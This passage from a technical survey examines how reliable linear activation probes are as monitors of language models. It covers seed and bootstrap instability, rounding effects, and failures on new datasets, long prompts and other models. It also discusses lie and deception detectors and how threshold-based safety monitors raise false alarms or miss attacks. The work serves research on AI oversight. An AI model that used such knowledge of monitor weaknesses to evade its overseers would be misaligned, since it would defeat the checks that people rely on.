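The loss is zero on every question, and the probe's answer is always h. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express h in a particular model, or that training would find it. So whether CCS finds truth is an empirical question that depends on which features stand out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then fitted CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used 50 seeds, which changed only the probes' starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The probes formed two groups, and a substantial number predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both statements in a pair the same probability and have a high loss, so these probes must have responded to the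 combination of the added word and the answer.

In another experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the probes predicted Alice's answers for those texts, while the others mostly predicted the real topic. On other texts, the probes generally did well. A researcher who ran one seed could have concluded either that the probe predicts Alice's answers or that it predicts the real topic, and the average accuracy over seeds would not have been typical of either group. Reports of repeated seeds should therefore give every seed's score, or at least plot the distribution.

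Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, varied less between seeds. But in the first experiment they reliably distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead of detecting sentiment, so agreement between seeds is not evidence that a probe reads the intended property.

Researchers could list a model's truth-like features and identify the right one if there were only a few. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many groups and characters helps a model predict Internet text. However, they acknowledge that when the prompt in their experiments stated Alice's opinion outright, the probes may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the answer.

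Later work tried to repair the method. The most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to remove such distractions. For example, if one cluster contained only "Banana" prompts, the added word would no longer vary within it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports more encouraging results from models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, both supervised and unsupervised probes generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, and from easy questions to hard ones. This is good evidence that unsupervised probes can find something close to truth, but researchers still need to check what a particular run has found.

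### Different weights, same readings

You can compare two fitted probes by the cosine similarity of their weights or by how often their predictions agree. Two probes can be similar on one measure and different on the other. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) uses cosine similarity to compare variants of CCS, and suggests that future work also measure agreement between predictions.

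Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, (a, a). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give it the score a, so they agree on every prompt even though their cosine similarity is zero. Adding a penalty on ‖w‖² would give the weights (½, ½), which produce the same scores with a shorter vector. Real activations contain many strongly correlated coordinates, so refitted probes can differ much more in their weights than in their scores.

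*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), which fits linear classifiers to an image model, uses a cosine that takes these correlations into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and cos_Σ is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores. In the example, all four entries of Σ are equal, so cos_Σ is 1. Over five refits, the paper's overall decision boundary was reproducible, but the eight axes the researchers had divided it into were not.

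The two probes in the example agree only while the coordinates stay equal, and new kinds of prompt or further training could make the coordinates differ. Used as steering vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would change different parts of the activation. Unstable weights are therefore a serious problem for anyone who interprets the direction or steers along it, but not necessarily for someone who only needs the scores.

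Four measures together give a reasonable picture of stability:

| Measure | What to compare across refits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The weight vectors, in the same coordinates | Different weights can give identical scores |
| Rank correlation | The order in which the probes rank the same test prompts | A shift that moves every score past the threshold |
| Spread of AUROC | The AUROC of each probe on the same test set | Probes that make equally many errors on different prompts |
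| Movement of the threshold | The threshold each probe needs for a fixed false-alarm rate, in standard deviations of the harmless scores | Changes in the order of prompts far from the threshold |

Equal AUROCs can hide a great deal of disagreement. Suppose A, B and C are harmful prompts and D, E and F are harmless. One probe ranks them A, B, D, C, E, F and another ranks them C, B, E, A, F, D. Both have an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. Spearman's rank correlation is

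ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a prompt's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ is only 0.09. If each probe flags its top three prompts, the first misses C and the second misses A, and they raise different false alarms.

A high rank correlation can also be misleading. If two probes each separate two equally large classes perfectly, their rank correlation over a large test set will be about 0.75 even when their rankings within each class are unrelated. It is worth calculating the correlation within each class too.

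The right threshold can change even when the old and new weights have a cosine similarity close to 1, because some coordinates of real activations have very large values. If a coordinate is always near 100, changing its weight from 0 to 0.05 adds about 5 to every score. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.05) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, and the ranking may hardly change, but an operator who kept the old threshold could flag nearly everything.

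### How stable are fitted directions?

Researchers often use the bootstrap to see how much a direction depends on its training examples. They draw n examples at random with replacement from the original n, refit the probe on this sample, and repeat. Each sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than once.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports 200 such refits for directions that represent moral concerns such as care and sanctity. The average cosine with the full-data direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80, the paper's threshold for stability, in the later ten. The paper therefore advises caution about its results for early layers, which include the layer where the concerns were furthest apart.

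A threshold of 0.80 is less demanding than it looks, because each refit reuses examples from the full dataset. If the labels carry no information, a difference-of-means direction fitted to the full dataset is pure sampling noise. Resampling adds more noise of about the same length, roughly at right angles to the first when the activations vary in many directions. The expected cosine between the refitted and full-data directions is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71. By the same reasoning, a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from two independent datasets of the same size. The cosine expected from uninformative labels will differ for other kinds of probe, and researchers can measure it by running the same bootstrap with shuffled labels.

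*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model that encodes molecules, found that directions for most chemical properties had a median cosine close to 1 over 100 refits. The paper warns that a direction this stable may still reflect a confounding property, because a confound present in the whole dataset is present in every resample.

The bootstrap also keeps the wording of the original examples, so it can't show what would happen if another researcher wrote new ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) test this in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They study how a model can acquire a preference, such as a liking for owls, from number sequences written by another model that has it. They track the preference with a direction computed from the log probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of answers under different system prompts. This direction is in the space of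 output probabilities, not activations, but the researcher still has to choose the wording.

When Liu and colleagues rewrote the questions and system prompts, they recovered a stable common direction for owls, tigers and whales. The directions agreed only partly for cats and were unstable for dogs. The same method on the same model can thus measure one animal preference reliably and another poorly, so stability for one trait is weak evidence of stability for another.

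Even the owl measurements differed somewhat. Training on the number sequences moved the model 8.3, 8.1 and 6.7 units along the owl directions from three sets of prompts. When a training penalty held the first measurement near zero, the model still moved 0.4 units along the second direction and 1.1 along the third. The movement along the third was about a sixth of what it was without the penalty, and someone using only the first set of prompts would have missed it.

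### Rounding errors and changed verdicts

A probe can also give different readings without being refitted. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, can change the order of additions and therefore the activations that the probe reads.

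In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters, using one batch size and number format for each probe, then tested each probe with other batch sizes and formats. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not.

For probes that read the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Probes that read the model's own output were less consistent:

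| Position the probe reads | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts changed (%) | Changed when the text matched (%) | Changed when the text differed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 |

Most of the changes happened because the model had written different text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. In bfloat16, when only the batch size changed, the two runs had produced different tokens by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts that Khatri compared.

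Accuracy changed much less than the individual verdicts did, because verdicts that became wrong largely cancelled out verdicts that became right. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points, since most of the affected examples were close to the threshold. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree. The tasks were fairly easy, and rounding would probably affect a safety monitor with a strict threshold on harder data more. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so the study can't show whether rounding matters more than the choice of seed.

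### Setting up repeated fits

An experiment with repeated fits should measure the effects of the random seed and the training data separately. The researcher first keeps the data fixed and changes only the starting weights and the order of examples. For a penalised linear probe, these fits should be practically identical, and if they aren't, the optimiser has not converged. The researcher then keeps the seed fixed and refits the probe on bootstrap samples of the data.

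The researcher should set the test set aside before resampling, because otherwise copies of one example can land in both training and test data. Matched pairs and prompts from the same scenario should stay together here too, so the researcher should resample whole groups. Each refit should repeat every step that used the training data, including standardisation and the choice of layer and threshold. The researcher should test all the refitted probes on the same prompts, so that differences between test sets aren't mistaken for differences between probes.

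About 20 refits are enough to reveal that a probe's solutions fall into two groups, if the split is as even as it was for the CCS probes. Rarer failures take more refits to detect, because a solution that appears for one seed in fifty has a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 refits.

Publishing the best seed exaggerates performance for the same reason as publishing the best layer. If AUROCs across seeds are normally distributed with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten seeds will average 0.88 and the best of 100 will average 0.90. If the differences between seeds are due to chance on that test set, the best seed's advantage will disappear on new data. If some seeds really are better, the published probe may be as good as reported, but another researcher who trains one probe by the same method should expect 0.85.

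Researchers can legitimately choose a seed on validation data if they report its score on separate test data and say how many seeds they tried. The score then measures the whole procedure, including the search over seeds. Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs this way. They repeatedly resampled from their 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation loss and recorded its test loss. Their chosen design beat an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these simulations. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, in only 51%, so they could not say which of the two was better.

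## Does a probe hold up on new data and in other models?

A probe can be stable across refits and still fail on prompts from other sources. Researchers can test it on held-out examples from the same source, on other people's datasets for the same concept, or in a model that another developer trained independently. Success on one of these tests is only weak evidence that the probe will succeed on the others. For example, Tsatsos's probes all scored lower on OR-Bench than on held-out XSTest prompts.

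### New datasets for the same concept

The gap can be much larger. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether language models represent the difference between valid and impossible statistics. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagree about a figure, such as a company's customer retention. In some threads, one source reports a confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, which is far too narrow for a sample of that size. Threads about marketing instead contain an impossible p-value, and threads about public health contain an implausibly high correlation.

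A probe on OLMo 3.1 separated valid from impossible statistics with an AUROC of 0.995 within the retention threads. But when Pradhan and Goley trained difference-of-means probes on one domain and tested them on another, they averaged an AUROC of 0.52 on Qwen 32B and 0.56 on OLMo, and a small neural network did no better.

Such a result could also mean that the procedure can't detect anything that transfers. As a positive control, Pradhan and Goley used the same procedure to detect whether a source's method suited its problem, and those probes reached 0.83 and 0.92 across domains. But the control was easier, because it replaced the whole description of the method, while the numeric contrast changed only a few characters in some domains. The impossible retention claims also include an extra p-value, so a probe could reach 0.995 by detecting that instead of validity.

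When the models read each claim alone, probes separated the classes across domains but sometimes ranked them in reverse. A probe trained on public-health claims had an AUROC of 0.00 on retention claims in both models. An operator without labels from the new domain would not know to flip the sign of the probe's scores.

The probe with the best held-out score may also generalise worse than others. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models' answers to questions from one trivia dataset, TriviaQA. A conventional probe predicts whether an answer is correct. For their alternative, they appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each got both words equally often, so an answer's length or style no longer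 predicted the label.

The conventional probe did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models. On two unseen datasets, the alternative did better in five of six comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, though 0.57 is close to chance. The probes also read different token positions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference in performance.

Deception probes have the additional problem that deception covers many behaviours. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe with near-perfect scores on familiar data can fall below chance elsewhere. It describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on subsets of this collection, including ones in which models try to convince a user that they are human, hide what they know about a user's gender, or give false answers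 to questions about weapons. On one subset built from hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the other probes missed, although the successful probe may have relied partly on features of the benchmark.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. For example, a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on text in chat format. One response is to train on much more varied data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, but notes that the data is largely artificial and that only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead favours probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

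### Leave-one-dataset-out tests

A researcher with five datasets for one concept can train a probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with each dataset in turn. The researcher should make every choice, including which layer to probe, using only the four training datasets. The researcher should report all five scores, because an average of 0.85 could hide a score of 0.55. Training a second probe on the fifth dataset and testing it on held-out examples from that dataset also helps explain a failure. If the second probe does well where the first failed, the fifth dataset contains a readable signal, and the mix of training datasets is the likely problem.

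In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) ran a similar test on kinds of conversation. Language models wrote the training data, a common practice because real examples are scarce. Checkervarty removed each kind in turn and measured how much of the improvement from training on the full set remained.

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real | Improvement kept, synthetic | Improvement kept, real |
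|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| Reply that could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

The AUROCs are for probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. For all three concepts, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a new kind to get half the possible improvement on that kind. Adding more kinds of conversation therefore helps much more than adding examples of each kind when the concept is instruction-following, but it helps little when the concept is high-stakes situations. Testing on synthetic data alone would have overstated transfer on real conversations by 0.11 to 0.21.

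### Reading the situation instead of the action

A probe that predicts what a model is about to do would be more useful than one that describes the prompt. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three failed attempts to build a predictive probe. In one experiment, the researchers read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the end of unsafe text they had placed in its response. Probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

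A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.80 without detecting anything about the coming action. Suppose a model misbehaves on 80% of prompts in one domain and 20% in another, and the test set has the same number of prompts from each domain. If we pair each misbehaving case with each well-behaved one, a probe that detects only the domain will score the misbehaving case higher in 64% of pairs and tie in 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though it does no better than chance within either domain. Fomin and colleagues' results across domains fit this explanation, since training on one domain gave no improvement on another in five of six cases.

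In another experiment, a direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base model with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet its score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 342 cases where the model then continued unsafe text. A direction that distinguishes two models can therefore fail to warn of unsafe behaviour.

The label may also describe only the situation the model is in. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, another ICML paper, tests a probe on an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The probe scored 0.998 on attacks shown as visible overlays. But the label recorded only whether an overlay was present, so the score could not show whether the model had recognised a malicious instruction.

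Prediction is still possible despite these failures. *Goal-Drift Probes*, also from ICML 2026, predicts an agent's failure in ALFWorld, a simulated household, three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The signal remained after the researchers removed linear information about the step number, and it generalised to held-out task types. But all the tasks came from one environment, and an agent that has already lost track of its goal may be easier to detect than one that is about to choose a harmful action.

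### From short inputs to long ones

A probe that detects harmful requests can fail when the prompt's length changes, even if the request stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
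|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention in 10-token windows, highest window | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 1% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in long prompts. If a 100-token request raises the score of each of its tokens by 10, the average rises by 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but by only about 0.001 in one of 900,000. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, largely avoided both problems. Training on long prompts worked slightly better on this test but cost 22 times as much.

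### Why thresholds fail when AUROC holds

A monitor can also raise too many false alarms on new data, even when it still scores most harmful prompts above harmless ones. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, set a threshold at which 5% of harmless prompts from one dataset would trigger an alarm, then applied it to XSTest's safe prompts. Probes trained on the same model flagged 27% of them and probes carried over from another model flagged 31%, although both kinds had an AUROC of about 0.97 on XSTest.

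A shift in all the scores is enough to cause this. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their mean. If harmless prompts in the new dataset score 1.15 standard deviations higher, 31% of them will exceed the threshold. If the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, the AUROC will not change.

The remedy is to set the threshold on harmless traffic from the place where the monitor will run, and this requires no harmful examples. When Alpman and Altun set it on half of XSTest's safe prompts, the false-alarm rate on the other half was about 5%. Any scoring method would give a similar rate, because the two halves are random samples of the same prompts. The share of unsafe prompts caught at that rate is more informative. The carried-over probes caught 81%, and difference-of-means probes trained on the model itself caught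 86%. Small calibration sets are risky, because with 125 safe prompts the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in about one split in twenty.

### Why a direction can't be copied between models

The coordinates that a probe's weights refer to are largely arbitrary. Suppose we rotate a trained model's residual stream by a matrix Q, so that every activation h becomes Qh, and adjust all the weights that read from or write to the stream to compensate. Apart from some details of normalisation, the model will produce the same text. But the old probe w now computes w·Qh instead of w·h, so we have to replace it with Qw to get the original output.

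Independent training runs start from different random weights and may not end up with the same internal coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers. A successor trained from the same base model does inherit that model's coordinates, at least at first.

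Different models may still arrange the same sentences in a similar pattern. An orthogonal Procrustes map finds the rotation that best lines up the two patterns. The researcher runs a set of unlabelled sentences, called anchors, through both models and subtracts each model's mean activation. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations for sentence i in models A and B, the map R minimises

Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

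while preserving lengths and angles. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition: if Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ = USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. The probe for model B is R w, where w is the probe for model A.

For example, suppose three anchors have activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in model A, and (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2) in model B. The best map from A to B is a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). This map changes the probe from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). A new prompt at (4, 2) in model A scores 14, and its counterpart at (−2, 4) in model B also scores 14. Using (3, 1) unchanged in model B would give −2.

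Real models match only approximately. If they differ in width, R can preserve lengths and angles only within a shared subspace. With 600 anchors, that subspace has at most 599 dimensions.

### How much survives the transfer

Alpman and Altun tested Procrustes maps on six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), giving 30 source-target pairs. They used 600 neutral sentences as anchors and read activations 60% of the way through each network. The table shows their results for the first 12 pairs, all between Qwen and Gemma models. The share kept is (carried AUROC − 0.5)/(own AUROC − 0.5), where "own AUROC" is the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model.

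| Property | Difference of means, own | Difference of means, carried | Share kept | Logistic regression, carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompt (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Difficult maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 74% | 0.62 |

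The other 18 pairs gave similar results on the first four properties, with 94% to 99% kept on the first three and 87% on TruthfulQA. Alpman and Altun did not test sycophancy on those pairs. The XSTest result is especially encouraging because the probes were trained on a different dataset, JailbreakBench, so both the data and the model changed. On indirect prompt injections in documents of about 4,000 tokens, the scores of probes carried over from another model fell to between 0.72 and 0.76. Probes trained on short texts from the target model itself reached only 0.77, so document length was probably the main problem.

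The 30 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in ten of them. Two Qwen models may also share training data and design, so transfer between them could overstate transfer to an unfamiliar model. A leave-one-family-out test addresses this by using only source models from outside the target's family. In Alpman and Altun's test, averaging the probes carried over from the other three families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500. These figures exclude targets where a single carried-over probe already beat the target's own probe.

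Transferring a probe saves less work than you might expect from these percentages. A new probe trained on labelled examples from the target model matched the transferred one with at most four examples on XSTest and 57 on MATH-500. If the original training texts are still available, training a new probe takes little work and usually gives better results. Transfer is useful mainly when those texts no longer exist or can't be shared.

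### Why a better fit to the anchors did not help

A Procrustes map can only rotate. More flexible maps matched the anchors more closely, but their probes transferred worse. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression predicted the target's activations for new sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for Procrustes. However, averaged over the first four properties in the table, probes transferred with ridge regression had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.891 for Procrustes. Neural networks and other nonlinear maps showed the same pattern.

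Ridge regression penalises large weights, which mainly shrinks directions in which the anchors vary little. A direction with strength σ² keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of its size, where λ sets the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90% and one of strength 0.1 keeps 9%. This hardly affects the fit, because weak directions contribute almost nothing to the total error. The strongest quarter of directions accounted for 97.3% of the variance in the neutral sentences, but the other three quarters held about 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared weight and about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's. A map can therefore reproduce neutral text very well while nearly erasing directions the probe uses.

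The choice of anchors mattered more than the flexibility of the map. Replacing 600 anchor sentences of encyclopaedic prose with 600 drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten languages raised the AUROC of carried-over prompt-injection probes on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.781 to 0.887.

Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to a shared set of anchors, which gives every model the same coordinates without fitting a map. They report keeping 85% to 99% of above-chance AUROC on average, depending on the task. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, this method did much worse than Procrustes, with a median AUROC of 0.712 against 0.820 for the same kind of probe. Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos took theirs from each task's training data, which probably explains part of the difference.

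### Why difference-of-means probes transferred best

Logistic regression and similar methods give extra weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary little. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one coordinate and 0.2 in another, with variances of 4 and 0.04. A difference-of-means probe has weights (2, 0.2). Dividing by the variances gives (0.5, 5), which puts most of the weight on the second coordinate. That may be the best choice in the model the probe was trained on, but Alpman and Altun found that low-variance directions matched less well between models. These directions were also harder to estimate. When probes that relied on them were trained on two separate halves of the training data, the resulting probes had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for difference-of-means probes.

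Noise in the estimates is only part of the explanation, because more training data did not close the gap between the two kinds of probe on any of the four properties. On TruthfulQA, a larger training set raised one variance-adjusted probe's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 in the source model but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer. The probe had apparently learned more about features specific to the source model. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation on the source model makes this worse, because it favors probes that use these features.

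Difference-of-means probes don't always transfer better. On the unfamiliar prompt-injection dataset, logistic regression scored 0.835 and difference of means scored 0.781. A difference-of-means probe may also start from a much lower score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. Difference-of-means probes had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 in the models they were trained on, while probes partly adjusted for variance reached 0.96 to 0.98. The adjusted probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer through a ridge map, so the adjustment was worthwhile in this case.

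### Labels that depend on the model

In Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test, the label records whether the target model changes its answer to agree with the user, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models. A probe transferred accurately from a source model could therefore still fail because the two models behave differently. Labels for whether a prompt asks for something harmful don't have this problem, because they don't depend on which model reads the prompt.

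Alpman and Altun separated the loss caused by the transfer from the loss caused by disagreement between the models' labels. To do this, they scored the source probe in its own model with the target's labels. On the "counter-bias" prompts that both models shared, the difference-of-means AUROC was 0.913 with the source's labels and 0.800 with the target's. After the transfer, it was 0.798. Nearly all the loss therefore came from disagreement between the models, whose labels had a Cohen's κ of only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But over all 300 test prompts, the loss was smaller, and about 69% of it came from the transfer itself. That split is uncertain because it rests on 12 source-target pairs drawn from four models.

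Probes can transfer well between models even when the labels depend on the model. Bakker and Louizos's probes, which predict the multiple-choice option a model is about to select, kept 99% of their above-chance AUROC when transferred. They read the activation just before the answer, where every model has to represent its choice. Sadeghi and Becker's probes, which predict whether a model can answer a question, kept 89% to 96%. Their models agreed moderately on which questions they could answer, with a κ of 0.56 to 0.65.

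Good average transfer doesn't guarantee success on the next model either. Bakker and Louizos's probes, which predict whether a maths solution will be correct, scored 0.78 on average across four models but only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.785, so the information could be read from that model's activations. Only labels from that model revealed the failure. For a behavioural property, the most informative labels come from prompts on which the source and target models act differently, because a probe that still predicts the source model's behaviour will get those wrong.

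## Does a probe stay accurate while its model is trained further?

A model that is trained further starts with the original model's internal representations, so a probe is more likely to keep working after an update than on an unrelated model. But ordinary training objectives don't require the model to keep encoding information in the way the old probe was trained to read. An operator who updates a monitored model needs to know whether the old probe still works and, if it doesn't, whether a new one would.

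### Frozen and refitted probes

The usual test compares two probes on each new version of the model. The frozen probe keeps the weights, offset and standardisation fitted on the original version. The refitted probe uses the same training prompts, layer and penalty, but is fitted to the new version's activations. The researcher scores both on the same held-out prompts.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely meaning |
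|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The old probe still works |
| Falls | Holds | Drift has made the old probe stale, but the property is still readable |
| Falls | Falls | The property has become harder to read, or the labels no longer suit the model |
| Holds | Rises | The old probe still works but misses something that training added |

A refitted probe can score below the frozen one. Both are linear, so refitting could have produced the frozen probe's weights. A lower score therefore points to a problem with the fitting data. Tsatsos, for example, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model's probe scored about 0.76 and the chat model's own probe scored 0.735. The training and test prompts came from different sources, so fitting XSTest more closely did not raise the score on OR-Bench.

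The comparison is fair only if both versions of the model receive exactly the same tokens. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) added meaningless padding to Gemma 2 2B's prompts without changing its weights. The padding shifted the activations and made probes transfer worse. Chat templates can have the same effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements inside a chat template, using the same Llama 3.3 70B model. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56, but the probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A researcher who compared a base model on plain text with its chat version on templated text could easily mistake this effect for drift caused by training.

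### A probe during reinforcement learning

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran the test on a model whose developer had published checkpoints from reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigns tasks to several entities, adds distracting tokens, and ends with a question about one entity's task. The probe uses the activation at the end of the question to pick the right task from a fixed pool.

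The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714 over training, while the refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The gap of about 8 points shows that the original probe had become less suited to the later checkpoints and that refitting could recover some of the lost accuracy.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison can't separate rotation from loss of information, so we can't conclude that drift caused 0.078 of the loss and forgetting caused the other 0.072. The refitted probe may have done worse because the information had disappeared, or because the model had started to encode it in a form that a linear probe reads less well or needs more examples to learn. The frozen probe's extra loss could come from a rotation, from stretching along some directions, or from a shift in all the activations that moved them across the boundaries between tasks.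 In another measurement during code training, the refitted probe's accuracy showed no clear trend, so the evidence that the old probe went stale is stronger than the evidence that the model lost information. The study also used public checkpoints and had no comparison run with a different reward, so it can't show that the coding reward caused the change.

Refitted probes are also the right choice for tracking how a property becomes readable. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with public checkpoints from its original training, Ravulapalli and Chadha fixed the layer once and refitted the probe at every checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, but it stayed near chance in the two smallest Pythia models they tested. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 when the developer trained the base model on example conversations, then barely changed in later stages. A probe frozen on the base model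 could have missed much of that improvement. Fixing the layer matters because picking the best layer at each checkpoint mixes changes in the representation with changes in the choice of layer.

### Telling a changed model from a changed probe

The frozen-versus-refitted test compares accuracy, but some researchers need to compare the scores themselves, for example to learn whether training has made a model treat false statements as true. If they score the old model with its own probe and the new model with a new probe, the difference in scores reflects both the change in the model and the change in the probe.

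Sturgeon and colleagues separated the two by scoring both models with both probes. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as Charles Darwin, and they wanted to know whether the model had come to represent the characters' outdated beliefs as true. These are the average scores over 30 characters and 14,400 statements, with higher scores meaning "true":

| | Old probe | New probe |
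|---|---|---|
| Old model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| New model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

The average probe score falls by 0.715 between the old model with the old probe and the new model with the new probe. Changing only the model, with the old probe kept in place, accounts for 0.351 of that fall (first column). The remaining 0.364 appears when the new probe replaces the old one on the same activations, so about half of the apparent change came from changing the probe. With the new probe, changing the model lowers the average by 0.289, only 0.062 less than with the old probe, which suggests that the two probes measure nearly the same thing apart from a constant offset. Because the averages combine true and false statements, they can't show whether the model's beliefs changed. To test that, Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements on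 similar topics that the character would have rejected.

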